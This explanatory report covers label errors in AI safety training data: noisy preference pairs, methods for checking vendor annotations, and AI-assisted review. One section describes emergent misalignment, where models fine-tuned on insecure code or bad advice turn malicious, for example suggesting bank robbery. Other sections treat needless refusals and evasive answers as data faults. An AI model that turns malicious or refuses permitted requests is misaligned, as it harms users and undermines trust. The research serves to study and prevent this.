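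After ordinary DPO on the cleaned set, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to an average of 23.6 per cent of prompts across three safety tests. After training on the set four times as large, it did so for 72.2 per cent. For Qwen3, the figures were 32.9 and 58.5 per cent. The models' rankings matched the labels on only 61 to 63 per cent of held-out BeaverTails pairs, compared with 87 to 90 per cent of the cleaned pairs. The researchers concluded that the larger set was noisier.

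The effect of adding data differed too. The next table shows harmful responses from Qwen3 when the researchers trained it with their own method, which presents easy pairs before hard ones:

| Share of the training data used | Cleaned set | BeaverTails set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% (about 4,400 pairs) | 24.4% (about 18,100 pairs) |
| 75% | 16.1% (about 6,600 pairs) | 20.8% (about 27,200 pairs) |
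| 100% | 4.0% (about 8,700 pairs) | 23.2% (about 36,300 pairs) |

Doubling the clean data removed most of the harmful responses, while doubling the noisy data changed little. But half of the noisy set did better than half of the clean one, so a large imperfect dataset can work better than a clean one that is too small. On Llama 3, doubling the clean data made little difference. Each figure comes from a single run.

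The comparison also can't isolate the effect of wrong labels. The two sets have different prompts, and the larger one covers only 4,617 prompts, with nearly ten pairs each. Its pairs match every safe response to a prompt with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt, so one annotator's random mistake could spoil many pairs and act more like a systematic error. GPT-4o mini also cleaned the small set and judged the final responses, which probably favoured the models trained on that set.

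### Narrow errors that change a model broadly

Wrong examples on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

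Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money. They attribute this to features inside the model that correspond to characters in its pretraining data. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad advice on any subject, so training on such advice strengthens that character's feature, which also changes the model's answers on other subjects. Artificially strengthening one such feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

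Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. This matters for purchased data, because subtle errors are the ones reviewers miss. But others expect the reverse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that draws on 49 dataset files from this line of research, uses the most overt version of each dataset on the grounds that it is the most likely to cause misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues found that subtle errors caused more misalignment than obvious ones when 90 per cent of the data was wrong, but less at 75 per cent.

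Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong examples in a set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice examples were wrong, or 75 per cent of the code examples. The feature for a toxic character became noticeably more active at 5 per cent, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A developer could therefore use it as an early warning.

Ordinary vendor errors are unlikely to have such dramatic effects. These experiments used machine-written answers that were wrong in a consistent way, whereas a vendor's mistakes are usually mixed, and many are needless refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and that stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang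 and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code, and suggest that developers take most care over the data used near the end of training.

### Setting a tolerable error rate

No experiment supplies one error rate that suits every risk area, but the formula for swapped pairs gives a starting point. If $p$ is the true preference and $q_{\min}$ is the weakest learned preference that the developer will accept, the largest tolerable share of swaps is

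$$e_{\max} = \frac{p - q_{\min}}{2p - 1}$$

Here are three invented cases:

| Risk area | True preference | Weakest acceptable | Tolerable share of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a bomb | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Hateful speech by a character in a story | 0.90 | 0.85 | 6% |
| How much detail to give about an old crime | 0.70 | 0.65 | 12.5% |

Clear rules need the cleanest data, because even a few swapped labels prevent the model from becoming nearly certain. Nuanced rules can tolerate more swaps, but annotators also make far more mistakes on them, so they may still be the first to exceed the limit they can tolerate.

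The formula covers only random swaps in preference data, so a developer should check the limits by training:

1. Have experts correct a dataset for one risk area, so that its error rate is close to zero.
2. Add errors back at, for example, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and train a model on each version. Keep the prompts, the number of examples and their share of the whole mixture fixed.
3. Run the series twice. In the first, add only errors that answer a harmful request. In the second, add only needless refusals. The first should mainly raise the violation rate and the second the false refusal rate, and the two will usually deserve different limits.
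4. Copy real mistakes from the vendor's past work, since random swaps may do less damage than a consistent misreading. Include one run in which every example under a single rule is wrong.
5. Sample the responses at the temperature the product will use, and set the limit below the lowest error rate at which either result worsens by more than chance.

The limit on errors should apply within each risk area, and preferably within each rule, because the error rate for the whole dataset can be low even when one team always gets a particular rule wrong. If the errors in an area share a cause, the developer should send the affected examples back even when their number is below the limit. For rules where even one harmful answer is unacceptable, such as those on bomb-making, the developer can set the limit for harmful answers at zero and allow a higher limit for needless refusals.

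## Checking and correcting vendor annotations

After setting a limit on label errors, a developer needs to find out how many a delivery contains and decide what to do about them. The checks begin before the vendor's annotators start work and end with a trained model, and each misses errors that another can catch.

Many researchers publish nothing about their checks. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that about half (69) reported no quality assurance or were unclear about it. The fullest accounts come from teams that built general preference datasets, so their figures are only a rough guide to safety annotation.

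### Testing the annotators

Before paid work starts, candidates can take a qualification test made of examples that experts have labelled. For *MENLO* (2025), which collected ratings of AI responses in 47 languages, annotators first took the vendor's quizzes and then practice tests that the researchers had labelled. Anyone who scored below 80 per cent had to train again. The practice tests used English examples, so they checked whether annotators understood the guidelines but not how well they judged responses in other languages.

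A qualification test screens out annotators who have not understood the guidelines, but not those who work carefully on the test and rush afterwards. It can also pass people who handle only easy cases well. If 45 of 50 test items are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, someone who gets only the five borderline items wrong still scores 90 per cent. A test for safety annotators should therefore consist mostly of borderline items.

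During the work, a developer can check annotators by mixing in gold items, which experts have already labelled and annotators can't tell from the rest. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset about propaganda and emotion, the researchers mixed 100 gold texts into each round and discarded the work of annotators who scored below 70 per cent on them. One of the researchers had labelled the gold texts, so the score measured agreement with that person.

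A test with few gold items is unreliable. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, an annotator who is right 85 per cent of the time will fail about one time in six, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time will pass about one time in four. With 100 gold items and a pass mark of 80, the first annotator will fail about 7 per cent of the time and the second will pass about 2 per cent of the time.

Gold items need a correct answer, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often have none. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a way round this. The researchers used a vendor to collect personal preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. In training, 9.4 per cent of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one response had anything to do with the prompt. The researchers removed anyone who failed two of these tests, and each group of 500 annotators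 had to pass 85 per cent of its tests before starting the main work.

In the main phase, annotators also had to explain 28 per cent of their choices in writing, which helped auditors spot copied text and suspected chatbot use. The researchers removed more than 350 people over the whole project for repeatedly failing these and other checks. Attention tests catch people who don't read the responses, but not those who read carefully and misunderstand the policy, so safety work also needs gold items drawn from the policy's difficult cases.

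### Several annotators for each item

Careless mistakes also show up when several people label the same item separately. Suppose three annotators are each right with probability $p = 0.85$ and the developer uses the majority label. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.614 + 0.325 \approx 0.94$$

Two more annotators would raise this to about 97 per cent.

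The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose the vendor's trainer explained one rule wrongly, so that all three annotators get the same 10 per cent of items wrong. To be right 85 per cent of the time overall, each must be right on about 94 per cent of the other items. The majority is then right on 99 per cent of those items and none of the misread ones, or 89 per cent overall. Hiring more annotators from the same training session could never raise this above 90 per cent. If the three shared every error, the majority would be right 85 per cent of the time, the same as a single annotator, who would cost a third as much.

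### Estimating reliability without gold items

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, while the Dawid-Skene model estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of disagreements. Dawid and Skene proposed the model in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

For a choice between "violates" and "allowed", each annotator has two rates: how often they flag a prompt that truly violates the policy, and how often they clear one that is truly allowed. Nobody knows the rates or the true labels, so the method guesses the labels, uses them to estimate the rates, and then uses the rates to improve the guesses:

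1. Take the majority label as the first guess for each item.
2. Calculate each annotator's two rates as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use the rates to calculate the probability that each item violates the policy.
4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities, so that an item with a probability of 0.4 counts as four-tenths of a violation. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

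Step 3 uses the formula

$$P(\text{violates}) = \frac{\pi \prod_k V_k}{\pi \prod_k V_k + (1-\pi) \prod_k A_k}$$

- $\pi$ is the estimated share of items that violate the policy.
- $V_k$ is the chance that annotator $k$ would choose the label they chose if the item violated the policy.
- $A_k$ is the same chance if the item was allowed.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third annotator, Cleo, label 100 prompts. By majority vote, 40 violate the policy and 60 are allowed. Step 2 gives these rates:

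| | Flagged, of the 40 violations | Cleared, of the 60 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38 (95%) | 57 (95%) |
| Ben | 36 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Cleo | 24 (60%) | 42 (70%) |

For a prompt that Ben and Cleo flagged and Ana cleared, the majority label is "violates". In the formula, the term for a violation is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.0108, and the term for an allowed prompt is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0171. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.0108 / 0.0279, or about 0.39, so the best guess changes to "allowed". When step 4 recalculates the rates, the share of violations that Cleo catches falls from 60 to 55 per cent.

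*SkillAggregation* (2024) starts with a random guess, between 0.5 and 1, of how often each annotator is right, which assumes that every annotator does better than chance. The method needs some such assumption because the labels would fit equally well if every annotator had swapped "violates" and "allowed".

The model detects annotators who are careless or biased towards one label, but it can't detect a shared misreading, because it assumes that annotators make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. If Ben and Cleo misread a rule in the same way, their agreement makes them look reliable and Ana, who read it correctly, look careless. The basic model also doesn't account for how hard each item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which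 sets the probability of a correct label at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is.

Gold items can provide information that disagreements between annotators don't. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, the researchers kept the labels of the gold items fixed and set each annotator's initial error rates from their mistakes on those items. In safety work, a developer could do the same with gold items about the most nuanced rules, which annotators are most likely to misread in the same way.

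### Settling disagreements

In adjudication, a more expert reader settles the items on which annotators disagree. Three annotators who are each right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will all agree on about 62 per cent of items, so the expert has to read the other 38 per cent. If the expert is always right, only about 0.3 per cent of the labels stay wrong, because all three annotators are rarely wrong on the same item. With the misreading described above, at least 10 per cent stay wrong, and the expert never sees them because the annotators agreed. The expert should therefore also read a random sample of the unanimous items.

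Many teams discard disputed items instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 38 per cent of the samples from its preference dataset, which PhD students annotated. It removed 15 per cent because the annotators could not agree and 23 per cent because the criteria for judging the responses were too vague or too specific.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes work with a vendor in unusual detail. NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators from Scale AI to rate the helpfulness of responses on a five-point scale. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three ratings differed by more than two points. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

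Cohen's kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after these steps and some clearer guidelines. It reached 0.791 when the researchers removed another 10 per cent of samples because the ratings still differed too much. Some of this increase was inevitable because filtering removes disagreement. If five people choose between two labels at random, at least three will always match, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it still makes agreement after filtering a poor measure of how well annotators understood the task.

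*Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated a kappa of only 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 annotators' agreement on which response they preferred. It used 12,000 pairs, more than the 10,681 in the published dataset, so it probably included some that the HelpSteer2 researchers had filtered out. The two kappas also measure different things, since one measures agreement on ratings and the other measures agreement on preferences that researchers inferred from those ratings.

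Filtering by agreement is quick and removes many careless labels, but it keeps items that everyone misread and discards many borderline items. For safety data, paying an expert to settle the borderline items is usually worth the extra money.

### Auditing a delivery

Once the vendor has delivered the data, policy experts can read a random sample and count the errors. Suppose they read 400 items out of 10,000 and find 32 errors, a rate of 8 per cent. The standard error is

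$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} \approx 0.0136$$

The 95 per cent interval for the error rate is 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0136, or about 5 to 11 per cent. If the contract allows 6 per cent, we can't tell from this audit whether the vendor met that limit. If reviewers read 1,600 items and found the same error rate, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 9 per cent.

A rule for rejecting small batches can go wrong for the same reason. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which collected judgements about videos, inspected 20 per cent of each batch and gave the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10 per cent of the inspected items were wrong. If a batch of 100 contained 15 errors, the 20 inspected items would include two or fewer of them about 38 per cent of the time, and the batch would pass.

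The developer also has to define what counts as an error. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of company statements about modern slavery, a review of the first phase found that less than 1.2 per cent of the annotations were invalid, but it counted only formatting problems, such as missing dates. A vendor could quote a similarly low error rate for safety data in which many refusals were unnecessary.

A sample drawn from the whole delivery can also miss an error that affects a single rule. If questions about paracetamol make up 1 per cent of the data, a sample of 400 contains only about four of them. Auditors should therefore sample each risk area separately and look for several errors of the same kind. A strict limit on the error rate requires a large sample. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the examples about bomb-making are wrong, auditors need to read about 300 of them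 without finding an error.

### Finding suspect labels

An audit identifies only the errors in its sample. Correcting the 32 errors found among 400 items would leave about 770 in the 9,600 that nobody read. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a way to find suspects in the rest. Their method compares each label with the prediction of a classifier:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
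2. For each label $j$, calculate a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the classifier gave to $j$ on the examples that annotators labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

3. Find the labels whose predicted probability reaches their threshold for each example. If there is more than one, take the most probable. If it differs from the annotator's label, the example is a suspect.
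4. Estimate how many errors there are from the number of suspects.
5. Rank the suspects by how far the classifier's preferred label is ahead of the annotator's, and remove or review them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "violates" and 0.90 for "allowed". An annotator marked a response as allowed, but the classifier gives "violates" a probability of 0.75. This is above the 0.70 threshold, so the label is suspect. If the classifier had given "violates" 0.60 and "allowed" 0.40, neither would reach its threshold and the method would leave the example out of the count. Separate thresholds correct for a classifier that is generally more confident about one label than another.

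For step 4, suppose annotators marked 8,000 responses as allowed and 2,000 as violations. Among those marked as allowed, 5,700 are confidently allowed, 300 are confidently violations, and the rest reach neither threshold. The estimated error rate is 300 out of 6,000, or 5 per cent, which gives an estimated 400 errors among all 8,000. If 10 per cent of the confident cases among the 2,000 marked as violations are wrong, that adds an estimated 200. The estimated total is 600 errors in 10,000 labels, or 6 per cent.

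Northcutt and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. They estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, had the more general label "projectile". Removing images with suspected label errors before training moderately improved the accuracy of image classifiers.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. In safety data it also depends on the item, since annotators make more mistakes on borderline prompts. It is a bigger problem when annotators consistently make the same mistake, because the classifier learns it and predicts the same wrong labels. The method therefore catches scattered errors better than systematic ones.

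A person should review the examples that confident learning flags as mislabelled before anyone deletes them. When *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied the method to the image dataset CIFAR-10, the errors it found did not match those that people recognised. Confident learning also needs labels to check, so before using it on SFT data, a developer would have to label each response as following or breaking the policy.

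### Feedback to annotators

Correcting one delivery improves the next only if the annotators learn what they got wrong. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, the project leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items two or three times a week. They sent each annotator corrections with a brief explanation based on the guidelines. The annotators then corrected their own work without looking at anyone else's.

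Feedback to annotators is harder to give through a vendor. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) compared two groups of annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. Both wrote conversations in which an AI model had to answer from supplied documents. One group worked for IBM, was paid by the hour and talked directly to the researchers. The other worked for an outside service, was paid per task and got all instructions and corrections through an intermediary. The first group spent more time on each task and produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. The difference in pay could explain some of this, and the study did not involve safety labels.

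Feedback can correct a misreading that annotators share, which voting can't. But a reviewer who misunderstands a rule will teach the mistake to everyone, so someone else should supply the gold items for the next round.

### How Meta handled preference annotations

Meta described in the Llama 3 paper how it collected general preference data. Annotators talked with the models and compared responses from two different models at each turn. They rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. They could then improve it by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Some examples therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first.

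Meta trained its reward models and ran DPO only on pairs whose preferred response was "significantly better" or "better". It also analysed the quality of the data it collected, gave annotators "systematic, actionable feedback", and asked for more complex prompts as the models improved. It did not report how much data it rejected or corrected, or how much each step helped.

The editing step is especially useful when both responses in a safety pair are unsafe, as was common in Llama 2's data, because the annotator can make the preferred one safe. The filter on preference strength removes many pairs that annotators found hard to rank and were likely to get wrong. But it relies on the annotators' own confidence, and someone who has misread a rule may rate the wrong response as "significantly better".

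Vendors may also use such a scale differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from two vendors. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose "better", while Translated's, who handled the non-English tasks, gave more answers near the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Meta's filter would keep a larger share of Scale AI's pairs from this data, even if both vendors' annotators had understood the task equally well.

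### Deleting, relabelling or rewriting

Deleting bad examples takes little work, but it can change the mixture. Suppose a delivery has 1,000 adversarial examples, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and 1,000 borderline ones, of which 30 per cent are wrong. Deleting the errors leaves 980 adversarial and 700 borderline examples, and a model trained on this mixture will probably refuse more harmless requests. The deleted examples are also likely to be the hardest.

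Meta first filtered its coding data for Llama 3 to keep only the responses that earlier versions of the model had given full marks. Its benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed, and reported that this gave the best results.

Relabelling works when the content is fine and only the label is wrong. If the preferred response in a pair is an attack outline and the rejected one is a refusal, an expert can swap the labels. When annotators have misread a rule, the developer should relabel every example under that rule, including those on which all annotators agreed. The new annotators need the corrected guideline, or they may repeat the mistake.

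SFT examples have no label to swap, so a wrong response needs rewriting. A preference pair also needs rewriting if both responses break the policy. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators commented on each response, the researchers combined the comments, and a separate group of annotators edited the response to address them. Rewriting takes longer than swapping a label or deleting an example, so it makes most sense for borderline prompts, which are hard to replace. Reviewers should delete an example if its prompt is unusable or if the dataset already has many like it.

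### Training with and without the delivery

As a final test, the developer trains one model on its existing data and another on the same data plus the delivery, with the same settings, and measures both error rates on prompts that appear in neither set. If the delivery makes the model worse, a second comparison can show whether wrong labels are the reason. Experts correct a sample of the delivery, and the developer trains one model on the original sample and another on the corrected sample. The prompts and the number of examples stay the same, so any difference comes from the corrections.

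Here is an invented result with a sample of 1,000 examples:

| Training data | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 6% | 8% |
| Existing data and the sample as delivered | 3% | 15% |
| Existing data and the corrected sample | 3% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on the sample halved the violation rate, but the sample's needless refusals made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The developer should return the borderline examples to the vendor and can keep most of the rest. A developer who saw only the first two rows might have blamed the added refusals on the number of safety examples and ordered fewer.

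With 1,000 adversarial prompts, the standard error of the difference between 6 and 3 per cent is about 0.9 points, not counting variation between training runs. The developer should also compare results for each risk area, because a rule the vendor misread may affect only a few test prompts.

The training comparison can miss errors in a small delivery, since a few hundred examples may have no measurable effect on a model already trained on many thousands. A delivery with perfect labels may also bring no improvement if the model already handles those prompts well. A developer should therefore use the audit to decide whether the vendor met the contract, and the training comparison to decide whether to use the data and order more.

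## Using AI models to check or replace human annotation

Policy experts can read only part of a large vendor delivery, so developers use AI models to choose what the experts read, to suggest corrections, and sometimes to write or label the data in place of a vendor. Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to support the quality checks on its safety data but did not describe them, so it is unclear whether they flagged suspect labels, proposed new ones or did something simpler. Meta gave more detail about how models filtered the rest of its fine-tuning data.

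### Filtering by model scores

Meta scored the quality of Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in two ways. Its reward model scored each example, and those in the top quarter counted as high quality. Meta also prompted a version of Llama 3 to rate responses on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and only those with full marks counted as high quality. The two scores often disagreed. Meta kept examples that were high quality by either score, because this rule found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test set.

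Meta's rule also keeps more bad examples. For instance, it would keep a needless refusal that the reward model scores in the top quarter for its politeness, even if its Llama rating is low because it doesn't follow the instruction. A developer looking for label errors should instead send an example to a person if either score is low.

Meta also used model scores for the stricter filter on its coding data. Earlier versions of Llama 3 could give each response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only the responses with both points. The filter removed many of the hardest prompts until Meta revised their responses.

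### Errors in data that people had passed

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise other models' answers, then ran it on training data that human annotators had already approved (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To train it, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug, so that it was clear what a good critique should find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind they ranked highly.

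CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

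The test of CriticGPT closest to checking a vendor's work used ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating.

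The gap between 24 and 6 per cent arose partly because CriticGPT picked out answers that were more likely to contain errors and partly because its critiques helped reviewers notice them. Showing reviewers the same answers without the critiques would separate these effects. Some reviewers may also have believed false complaints in the critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected data to see whether the model improved. They warn that critic models may remove some human biases but add "new consistent biases" that make training worse.

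### Reading only what a model flags

Suppose 10,000 annotations contain 800 errors (8 per cent). A model catches 80 per cent of the errors, and 40 per cent of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 640 real errors and 960 correct annotations, 1,600 in all. People read those 1,600 and correct the 640 errors. To correct as many by reading at random, they would have to read 80 per cent of the whole set:

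| | People read flagged items | People read at random |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Errors corrected | 640 | 640 |
| Errors left | 160 | 160 |

Suppose $N$ items have an error rate $e$, and a model catches a share $r$ of the errors, with a share $p$ of its flags correct. People then read $Nre/p$ flagged items to find as many errors as they would in $Nr$ random ones. The reading falls to a fraction $e/p$, here 0.08/0.40, or one-fifth. A model whose flags were right only 8 per cent of the time would save no reading. Taken at face value, CriticGPT's figures give a fraction of about a quarter (6/24).

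The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge every flagged item correctly. If they wrongly accept a tenth of the 960 false flags, they add 96 errors, so 256 remain instead of 160.

Checking the items that the model flags also doesn't reveal which errors it misses. If 100 of the annotations fall under a rule about paracetamol, and the model misreads that rule the same way the annotators did, it will flag none of them. The delivery would look much cleaner overall, while every label under that rule stayed wrong. Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the items that the model did not flag. In a sample of 400 from the 8,400 unflagged items, they would expect to find seven or eight errors, which would suggest that between about 50 and 270 remain. As in any audit, they should also sample the most nuanced rules separately.

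A model that checks labels against a written policy can find both harmful text marked as safe and harmless text marked as unsafe. *CourtGuard* shows a realistic bomb threat, written in the bomber's voice, that human annotators of the HarmBench dataset had marked as safe. It also shows factual, balanced answers in BeaverTails that annotators had marked as unsafe. These are selected examples, and the original annotators may never have seen the policy CourtGuard applied, which came from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks.

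*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tests this kind of review on cybersecurity tests, where the answers are clearer, by auditing their answer keys. The researchers flagged a question when at least half of the models they tested chose the same "wrong" answer. GPT-5.4 then searched official sources, such as public databases of software vulnerabilities, and decided whether the answer key was at fault. Two people checked 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 81 to 97 per cent.

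A model that checks safety labels has only the developer's policy to check them against, because no official database can settle questions such as whether a user has hinted at self-harm. Its judgments therefore can't be clearer than the policy. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects datasets that translate sentences into formal logic, uses an answer format that would help reveal where a policy is unclear. The model answers "yes", "no" or "?", and proposes a correction when it answers "no". In safety work, many "?" answers under one rule would suggest a gap in the policy.

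### Giving people the uncertain cases

A developer can also accept a model's label when the model is confident and have people label the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses marked as accurate or inaccurate. A model that could search the web judged each sentence 50 times. Its majority verdict became the label, and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict became its confidence. When confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people rated the sentence instead.

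| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI model | 87.7% |
| AI model, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the model's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Human raters were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the model had low confidence. On those, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the model. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the improvement from 87.7 to 89.3 is probably slightly overstated.

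The figures also show that this method can't correct errors the model makes with high confidence. The model made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were in the sentences sent to people. It was confident about the other 125, so nobody read them. Confidence is a good guide to ordinary difficulty but a poor guide to misunderstanding, because a model that has misread a safety policy may still be confident in its labels. Fact-checking also has right answers that a diligent rater can look up, but many safety labels have no such answer.

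### Reviewers who follow the suggestion

People who see a model's answer tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotations from community discussions, for example by the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Workers chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggested labels when they could not see the suggestions, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they could, whether or not the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI.

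The suggestions saved no time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident. They also agreed more often, because they had seen the same answers. All five chose the same labels 8 per cent of the time without help and 38 per cent when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices.

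If a vendor gives its annotators a chatbot's labels to confirm, their agreement (kappa) will rise even if the labels are wrong. A model will also appear to perform better if the developer tests it against labels that people chose after seeing its answers. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues tested it this way. The task was subjective, so the experiment shows that the suggestions changed people's labels but not that the labels got worse.

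Jain and colleagues could measure how a model's assistance affected raters' accuracy, because the correct label for each sentence was known. Raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided raters when the model was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations did better when it was right (79.3 per cent against 71.3) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5). For safety annotation, the equivalent would be to show annotators the relevant rule and the part of the response it concerns, without a verdict.

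Even the search results and quotations stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate than raters without help. A developer whose annotators have worked on a policy for months should therefore test whether the assistant still helps them.

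Another remedy is to have people label each item before they see the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, and an expert then settled the disagreements under a refined guideline. The model's answers included clues that people had missed. For example, an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" points to a vegetarian speaker. A person still has to label every item, so this method improves the labels without reducing the amount of reading. It suits gold items and borderline prompts better than a whole delivery.

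Reviewers can also defer to labels already in the dataset. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, five researchers audited every item after automatic filtering. Two of them separately read each record of an agent's actions along with its labels, and a third settled disagreements. The audit changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only five records. The automatic labels may have been very accurate, or reviewers may have seldom questioned labels they could already see. An audit with the labels hidden would distinguish these explanations.

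### Principles in place of harm labels

Some developers have stopped asking people to label harmful responses. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained an assistant using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harm. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and SFT trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of responses using the same principles, and its choices replace human preferences.

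Anthropic gave four reasons for the method:

- AI could help people supervise other AI systems, so supervision could grow with the number of outputs.
- The assistant would stop giving evasive responses and would explain its objections to harmful requests.
- Anyone could read the principles behind its behaviour, which is much harder when they are spread over thousands of labels.
- Developers could change the objective without collecting new human labels.

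The second reason is consistent with a later finding by Chehbouni and colleagues. Of the preferred responses they read in Anthropic's earlier human-labelled data, 44.5 per cent were harmless only because they were unhelpful. *Constitutional AI* describes the assistant trained with its method as non-evasive and relatively harmless.

People still had to write the principles and label responses for helpfulness. In later work at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what is harmful. Human annotators faced the same problem in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where they were given a short definition of hate speech and fell back on their own opinions.

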